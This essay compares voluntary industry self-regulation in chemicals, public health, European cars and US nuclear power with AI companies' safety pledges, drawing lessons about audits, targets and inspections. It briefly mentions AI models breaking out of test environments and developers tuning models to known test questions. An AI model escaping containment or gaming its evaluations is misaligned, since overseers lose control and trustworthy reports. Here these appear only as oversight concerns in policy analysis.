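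Large plants also tend to pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each type of product and each year, King and Lenox estimated the emissions they would expect from a plant with a given number of employees:

expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

They then subtracted the expected emissions from the actual ones and put the difference on a standard scale to get each plant's score. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than expected for its size and product. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

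In 1990, members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and more of their business was in chemicals. They also worked in dirtier parts of the industry and polluted more than expected even for those parts. Over the next six years, their environmental performance improved more slowly than that of non-members.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in these years, but the programme doesn't seem to explain the drop. In the company-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by turning public attention to the companies outside it, in which case it mainly affected companies that had made no pledge.

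The evidence that members improved more slowly is inconclusive. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign that members improved faster.

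### Adverse selection and free riding

Adverse selection is the tendency of a programme without entry tests or sanctions to attract members that want the reputation without the effort. The dirtier membership of 1990 is weak evidence of it, because most of those companies probably belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and so can't have joined for its sake. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They also polluted more for their size and product than companies that stayed out, though the difference was smaller. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join or that clean companies left to protect their names.

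Free riding is a different problem, because it can affect a programme even if its members were no worse than other companies when they joined. Suppose a clean-up costs a company $10 million and improves the whole industry's reputation by $20 million, which companies share in proportion to their sales. A company with 60 percent of sales gains $12 million, so it has a reason to clean up even if nobody else does. A company with 5 percent gains only $1 million, so it does better by leaving the work to others unless someone can penalise it. King and Lenox expected large companies like DuPont to join because so much of the industry's reputation was their own.

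Companies that join the programme may differ from those that don't, so researchers have to separate the effect of membership from the effect of those differences. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, did this by looking at regulatory pressure on a company's other plants. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway. That pressure should not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more when pressure elsewhere has led their owners to join, membership is the likely cause.

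A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so members' plants were roughly three and a half years behind similar non-member plants.

The method assumes that what a company learns by cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. This is questionable, since engineers at the same company talk to one another. But shared knowledge would tend to make members' plants cleaner, so it can't easily explain why they were dirtier.

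The result suggests that some companies made less effort after they joined than they otherwise would have. King and Lenox had described how this could happen. When every member displays the same badge, neighbours and campaigners find it harder to tell which companies deserve pressure. A company that has an accident can also cite its membership as evidence that it took care.

The government may also have treated members more gently. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. A voluntary programme can therefore weaken enforcement of existing law even if it doesn't stop a new law. Critics of the AI pledges have concentrated on bills in Congress and the states, but the pledges could also weaken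 enforcement if an agency such as the FTC scrutinised signatories less.

### The same programme may have prevented accidents

The two researchers who found higher pollution also found fewer accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. The researchers again used outside pressure on companies to correct for differences between those that join and those that don't. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

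The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two estimates differ, but both show one. An explosion destroys equipment, interrupts production and may lead to lawsuits, so a company has good reasons to follow advice on preventing one. Steady pollution costs the company much less, and few outsiders notice whether it falls by 3 percent or 6. The programme may have worked where its advice served the company's own interests. Shared advice on AI security might have a similar effect, since a developer loses a valuable asset if someone steals its model weights.

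Members' accounts of Responsible Care also varied. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized companies in which some said it had changed little except their paperwork, others used it mainly to advertise what they already did, and a few spoke of a "whole new way of thinking". Nearly all had become more involved with local communities, and all had begun to demand more of their distributors. The wording allowed all these responses, but the programme did lead companies to change some practices that outsiders could observe.

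### Outside audits made no measurable difference

The association announced major changes in 2002. By then, government rules covered most of what Responsible Care required. Quality Digest reported that 87 percent of the programme had gone beyond the law in 1988, but only 25 percent still did in 2002. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used previously confidential association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was the aim, the programme largely failed, though without it the rules might have come sooner or been stricter.

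The most important change was certification by independent auditors. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that it began in 2005 and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Companies had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that a company had a management system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. Certification did not require any particular level of emissions.

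*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the published version of this research, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in emissions at members' plants after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, so a new technology or regulation that affected both groups equally would not distort the comparison. On average, certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

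These results suggest that adding an auditor is not enough to fix a weak pledge, though the audits may have had a benefit too small to detect. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article about King's research, says that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, but that effective ones also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. Responsible Care had added third-party audits, but its members still faced little discipline.

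As written, the White House Accord goes further than Responsible Care did, because it calls for external auditors to assess whether a company's controls work. But its timetable allows audits to start before the minimum standards exist. If they do, the auditors may confirm only that the company has a safety team, a process and a committee, which is close to what the chemical auditors certified. Auditors would provide much better evidence if they tried to make a model break out of its test environment and reported how often it did.

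### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In 2011, the British government invited companies to help improve public health in England through voluntary pledges. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, as arguing that such partnerships could secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Defenders of the AI pledges make much the same case for soft law.

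Every partner in the Public Health Responsibility Deal had to accept five core commitments. Partners recognised that they had "a vital role to play" in people's health, and promised to encourage healthier diets, more exercise and healthier workplaces, and to "foster a culture of responsible drinking". A brewer could claim to meet the drinking commitment by printing a slogan on its bottles, regardless of how much its customers drank.

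Partners could then sign up to more specific pledges. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a systematic review, lists eight on food: two on labels, one on fruit and vegetables, and the others on salt, saturated fat, trans fat and calories. A restaurant chain could put calorie counts on its menus without reducing the salt in its food. Companies that choose from a list have a reason to pick the pledges that cost them least or that they have already started to carry out.

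In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) examined four exercise pledges made under the Public Health Responsibility Deal. They reviewed earlier research to see whether the promised actions were likely to work, and studied the partners' published plans and progress reports to judge whether the Deal had prompted anything that would not have happened anyway. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) set out to explain the Deal's "lack of impact" across all four of its areas: food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work.

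Graders of AI companies could likewise ask whether the promised actions work. A developer can keep a promise to red-team every model and still release a dangerous one if the testers miss the danger.

American food manufacturers made a pledge that was much easier to check. The same systematic review describes the Healthy Weight Commitment, in which 16 large companies began working together in 2009 and promised in 2010 to cut the calories they sold in the United States. Together they would sell one trillion fewer by 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. The pledge had a number, a deadline and a baseline, but the baseline was three years older than the pledge, so any cuts the companies had made between 2007 and 2010 counted towards the target. The target was also collective, so a company could sell as many calories as before and let the others meet it.

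Since 2018, Britain has charged manufacturers of sugary soft drinks a levy based on how much sugar the drinks contain. A company that cuts its sugar pays less, while a rival that keeps the old recipe pays the levy whether or not it signed a pledge. Under the voluntary Responsibility Deal, a company that changed its recipe risked losing customers to a sweeter competitor that faced no such charge.

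### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies share a reputation much as chemical companies do, and a serious accident at one could lead the public to distrust them all. This gives them a reason to act together, but not necessarily to reduce the danger. King and Lenox distinguish the air and water that chemical companies pollute from the reputation those companies wanted to protect. A trade association can defend that reputation by changing what people believe. An AI pledge that reassured the public would likewise protect its signatories' reputation, even if they did not change their models.

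Free riding may be a smaller problem in AI because there are fewer leading companies. By 1996, Responsible Care had about 160 members, many of them too small to affect the chemical industry's reputation. Each of the six companies that signed the Accord has more effect on the reputation of its industry. But an AI developer that spends an extra month on safety might lose its place at the front of the industry, which doesn't usually happen to a chemical company.

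AI companies set their own thresholds in Seoul, just as chemical companies set their own pollution targets and food companies chose their own pledges. In all three cases, the companies also wrote most of the reports on their progress.

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Anyone can buy a loaf of bread and have a laboratory measure its salt, and the law required chemical plants to report their emissions long before Responsible Care had outside auditors. Outsiders can similarly test some AI risks, such as how often a model answers dangerous questions. But nobody can measure how close a company has come to losing its model weights to a spy, or how likely its next model is to help someone cause a catastrophe. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

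Rare events make this harder. The larger estimate in the accident study implies that members' plants would have had about four accidents per 100 plants each year without the programme. That rate is high enough to show a pattern across a few thousand plants. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and a single disaster could do enormous harm before researchers had any pattern to study.

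AI also lacks a good comparison group, because nearly all the leading American AI developers signed the White House or Seoul commitments. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly because many chemical companies never joined. They note that in other concentrated industries, almost every company typically adopts a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify.

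The incident reports that California and New York require may eventually provide some of the missing data. Like the chemical emissions reports, they are legally required of large developers, including those that have not signed a pledge. Researchers could use them to see whether reported incidents become less frequent after the Accord's controls take effect, though they would have to allow for companies getting better at noticing incidents.

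## Car makers and nuclear operators: pledges with outside pressure behind them

European car makers and American nuclear operators made voluntary promises under much more outside pressure than chemical and food companies did. The car makers knew the European Commission would propose a law if they failed. The nuclear operators had a regulator that could close their plants, and their insurer eventually began reading their safety inspection reports.

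### One target for the whole car industry

In 1996, the European Union set out to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, according to Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*. The strategy combined voluntary industry commitments, better information for buyers, and taxes that favoured efficient cars (Council of the European Union, 2008). In March 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) offered to reach 140 grams by 2008. CORDIS's *Reduced carbon dioxide emissions from cars* puts this at 25 percent below the 1995 average of 186 grams. The Commission accepted the offer that summer, and Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

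The offer was 20 grams weaker than the EU's own goal, as one would expect if companies sign agreements to avoid something stricter. But it was more precise than any of the AI pledges. The European Commission's assessment (1998) pointed to a clear number, a deadline, a defined class of vehicles and an official emissions test.

The agreement set no target for any individual company. Suppose two equally large manufacturers promise an average of 140 grams, and one reaches 130 while the other stays at 170. The average is 150, so the industry has missed its target by 10 grams, but the second company can say that it never promised 140 for its own cars. Official reports also made it hard to assign blame, because they grouped the results by manufacturers' association. The European Commission (2010) still presented them this way after the agreement had ended, for continuity with earlier reports.

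The table gives the EU average for new cars in each year, in grams per kilometre on the official laboratory test.

| Year | Average | Year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 172 | 2008 | 154 |
| 2001 | 170 | 2009 | 146 |
| 2002 | 167 | 2010 | 140 |
| 2003 | 166 | 2011 | 136 |
| 2004 | 163 | 2012 | 132 |
| 2005 | 162 | 2013 | 127 |
| 2006 | 161 | 2014 | 123 |
| 2007 | 158 | 2015 | 120 |

The European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010) gives the 2008 average as 153.5 grams, 13.5 above the target. The industry had made about 70 percent of the cut it promised. Adjusting for a change in the test procedure since 1998 lowers the average only to about 152.4. The average includes cars from Japanese and Korean makers, who had until 2009 to meet the target, but that year it was still about 6 grams too high.

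The failure was visible well before the deadline. In 2004, average emissions needed to fall by almost 6 grams a year to reach 140 in time, but they fell by about 1 gram a year over the next two years. According to Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*, a 2007 Commission review concluded that the agreement had led to some reductions but had not met its target. The Commission proposed a law that December, a year before the agreement was due to end.

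### The 2009 law gave each manufacturer a target

The EU adopted the law in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams for the industry and a separate target for each manufacturer, based on the weight of its cars:

target = 130 + 0.0457 × (average weight in kilograms − 1,372)

A manufacturer's cars could therefore emit about 139 grams on average if their average weight was 1,572 kilograms. Heavier cars got a looser limit, but every company knew what its own limit was. The European Parliament explains that the law counted 65 percent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, to give companies time to change their designs. The law also set a goal of 95 grams for 2020.

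Until 2018, a manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 4 grams would owe €140 million. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the Commission also had to publish each manufacturer's results every year, so companies that met their targets no longer shared the blame when others missed theirs.

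The official average fell by about 2.3 grams a year between 1995 and 2007, and by almost 5 grams a year from 2008 to 2015. Some of the faster decline would have happened without the law. France introduced a tax on high-emission cars and a bonus for efficient ones in January 2008, fuel prices peaked that summer, and during the recession several governments paid people to replace old cars, which led many to buy small ones. Between 2010 and 2015, when the recession and the payments mattered less, the average still fell by about 4 grams a year, which is fairly good evidence that the law sped up progress on the test.

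Emissions on the road fell much more slowly. Researchers who compared the official figures with drivers' fuel use estimated that cars emitted roughly 10 percent more on the road than on the test in 2001, and roughly 40 percent more in 2015. On those estimates, real emissions fell by about 19 grams, from 187 to 168, while the official figure fell by 50. Most of the gap opened after 2007, so the law may have cut real emissions only slightly faster than the agreement had. A manufacturer that faces a large fine for a poor test result has a strong reason to design cars for the test. AI developers would have a similar reason if a pledge or a law tied penalties to their models' scores on a known set of questions.

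### Did the agreement cost a decade?

Critics can argue that Europe lost ten years by accepting a promise in 1998. The 2009 law took three years to start applying and six to cover every new car, so the same law adopted in 1999 would have started to apply in 2002 and covered every new car from 2005. This assumes that governments would have passed the law in 1999. They had made voluntary commitments part of their strategy in 1996, and countries with large car industries were still fighting over the details of the law in 2008.

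Defenders can reply that the agreement made the law easier to pass. Manufacturers that had promised 140 grams for 2008 could hardly call 130 impossible for 2015, and their public failure made another voluntary agreement difficult to defend. The years of emissions data also helped, though the EU collected them under a separate law from 2000, which it could have passed without any promise from the industry.

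The agreement probably caused some delay, but less than a decade. Governments could have reduced the delay by deciding in 1998 that a law would take effect automatically if the average was still above, say, 155 grams in 2005. The industry would have failed that test by 7 grams, almost two years before the Commission proposed its law. Legislators could attach a similar condition to an AI pledge if the pledge contains something they can measure.

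### Nuclear operators agree to inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter federal regulation and told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards as well. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident at any plant could have ruined all the operators.

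INPO's standards start from broad objectives. One that its inspectors applied in 1985 amounted to running the plant safely and reliably, which is as vague as most of the AI pledges. The inspectors made it precise by recording particular failures, comparing them with earlier visits and recommending changes. At one plant, they noted that managers did too little day-to-day monitoring and coaching, linked this to a finding from the year before, and told supervisors to observe the work more often. A vague objective does less harm when the same organisation interprets it for every company.

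By about 2010, INPO was inspecting every site every two years with a team of around 20 people. About a third were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant, and INPO then graded it from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately showed every plant's grade to all the operators' chief executives, and anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why to the others.

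The grades also affected what operators paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the operators own jointly, charges less for well-rated plants. It also requires its customers to be INPO members, so an operator that left INPO would put its insurance at risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could go further and order a plant to close.

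Operators also benefit commercially from INPO's advice. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Safer plants usually run for more of the year, so their owners can sell more electricity.

### Peach Bottom ignored its grades

This system faced a test in the 1980s at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, owned by Philadelphia Electric. The company's president sent the NRC a confidential letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history for the company's board (Austin, 1988). In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's top two executives. A year later, they gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low" and met the executives privately, but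 found them defensive.

The regulator was also worried. In June 1986, the NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty for violations caused by errors by the plant's operators, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. INPO inspected again in the autumn and raised the grade to 4.

Late in 1986, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the control room more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty and complained to management. When nothing changed, they told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The company's own investigation later collected reports of video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

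The plant closed because contractors went to a regulator with the power to close it. INPO had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its inspections, low grades and private meetings had not solved it. Neither had the involvement of the insurer, which had apparently been entitled to INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984.

INPO was much more effective after the shutdown. When the company blamed the operators and proposed a recovery plan, INPO told a committee of the board that the plan did not fix the underlying problems at headquarters. In January 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to send his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Both top executives soon lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites Rees's account as evidence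 of INPO's power. It is good evidence, but INPO used that power when the plant was already closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it.

### Secrecy and the regulator's share of the credit

INPO doesn't publish its grades, so people living near Peach Bottom could not have learned from it in early 1986 that the plant had received the lowest one. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC did not have to release safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The reports drew on candid comments by plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). Confidentiality may lead employees to tell inspectors more and chief executives to accept harsher grades. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether INPO is strict or what it does about a plant that keeps failing.

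When companies share a reputation, fear of public anger can lead them to improve their plants, but it can also lead them to hide problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's builder, and embarrassing details about both began to emerge. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, says that other operators pressed the two companies to settle before more came out.

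Researchers struggle to measure how much INPO improved safety. American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since its early years, and no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. But the NRC also tightened its rules after that accident, and every operator joined INPO, leaving no similar American plants outside it for comparison. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT study that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but that result depends on how well the model separates INPO's work from the regulator's. Inspectors from both organizations also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

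INPO's success may now weaken the regulator. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, also had fewer planned inspections. If operators cooperate with INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer NRC inspections could eventually make INPO less effective too.

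New companies may also stay out of INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The existing operators joined just after an accident threatened the whole industry. Many of the start-ups have never run a plant, and some regard INPO as another layer of bureaucracy.

### What AI has and lacks

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers have a shared reputation to protect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, warns in his 2025 article of an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island. He adds that even well-meaning companies can cause a disaster if each decides alone. Suppose six companies each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Companies would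 release dangerous models less often if they had to convince their competitors first.

Inspections by competitors would be harder to arrange in AI. In 1979, most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant learned little that would help their employer take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. The developers could instead rely on permanent inspectors, or on specialists who agree not to work for a developer for a year afterwards. Trout sees the beginnings of an AI equivalent of INPO in the Frontier Model Forum but thinks it has "a very long way to go".

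The inspectors would also need something stable to inspect. Nuclear plants use a small number of designs that change slowly, while AI developers release new models every few months. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares the two technologies, lists other difficulties, including AI's "black box" nature and uncertainty about what safety should mean. Inspectors could begin with practices that change less, such as who can copy a model's weights and how a company isolates its tests from the internet.

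Insurers put little pressure on AI developers to prevent catastrophes. Trout reports that existing AI insurance policies cover small and medium-sized product failures, and he recommends a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through an insurer they own together. Suppose such an insurer covers $20 billion of damage and a developer's new safeguards cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The insurer's expected loss falls by $100 million a year, so it can offer that developer a much lower premium. However, nobody has the records needed to tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance.

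The nuclear record also suggests that insurance isn't enough. Operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and since 1975 the law had required them to share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Yet they created INPO only after the accident. Trout argues that an insurer owned by its customers handles shared risks better than an ordinary one. That may be right, but NEIL's link to INPO did not prevent the failures at Peach Bottom.

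AI companies also lack a regulator like the NRC, although they face some government pressure. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the government can already stop a release, but companies don't know how to avoid this. INPO can help nuclear operators exceed the NRC's published rules, but an AI institute could not prepare its members to meet an unwritten standard.

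Several proposals would combine an industry body with government supervision. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, which American brokers fund and the federal securities regulator oversees. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so an AI body on this model could avoid INPO's difficulty with start-ups. RAND describes several ways to enforce AI security, from government-enforced standards to an industry group that certifies its members. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to recommend changes to industry groups and to how national regulators work with them.

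The companies that signed the White House Accord could copy INPO's grading system without waiting for a law. They have promised to hire outside auditors and to meet regularly. The auditors could grade all six companies on one scale, and the chief executives could see every grade at those meetings. But a bad grade may not be enough to make managers act. The managers of Peach Bottom knew for more than a year that their plant had the lowest grade or close to it. The auditors would therefore also need to send bad grades to each company's board and to an official who can delay a release.
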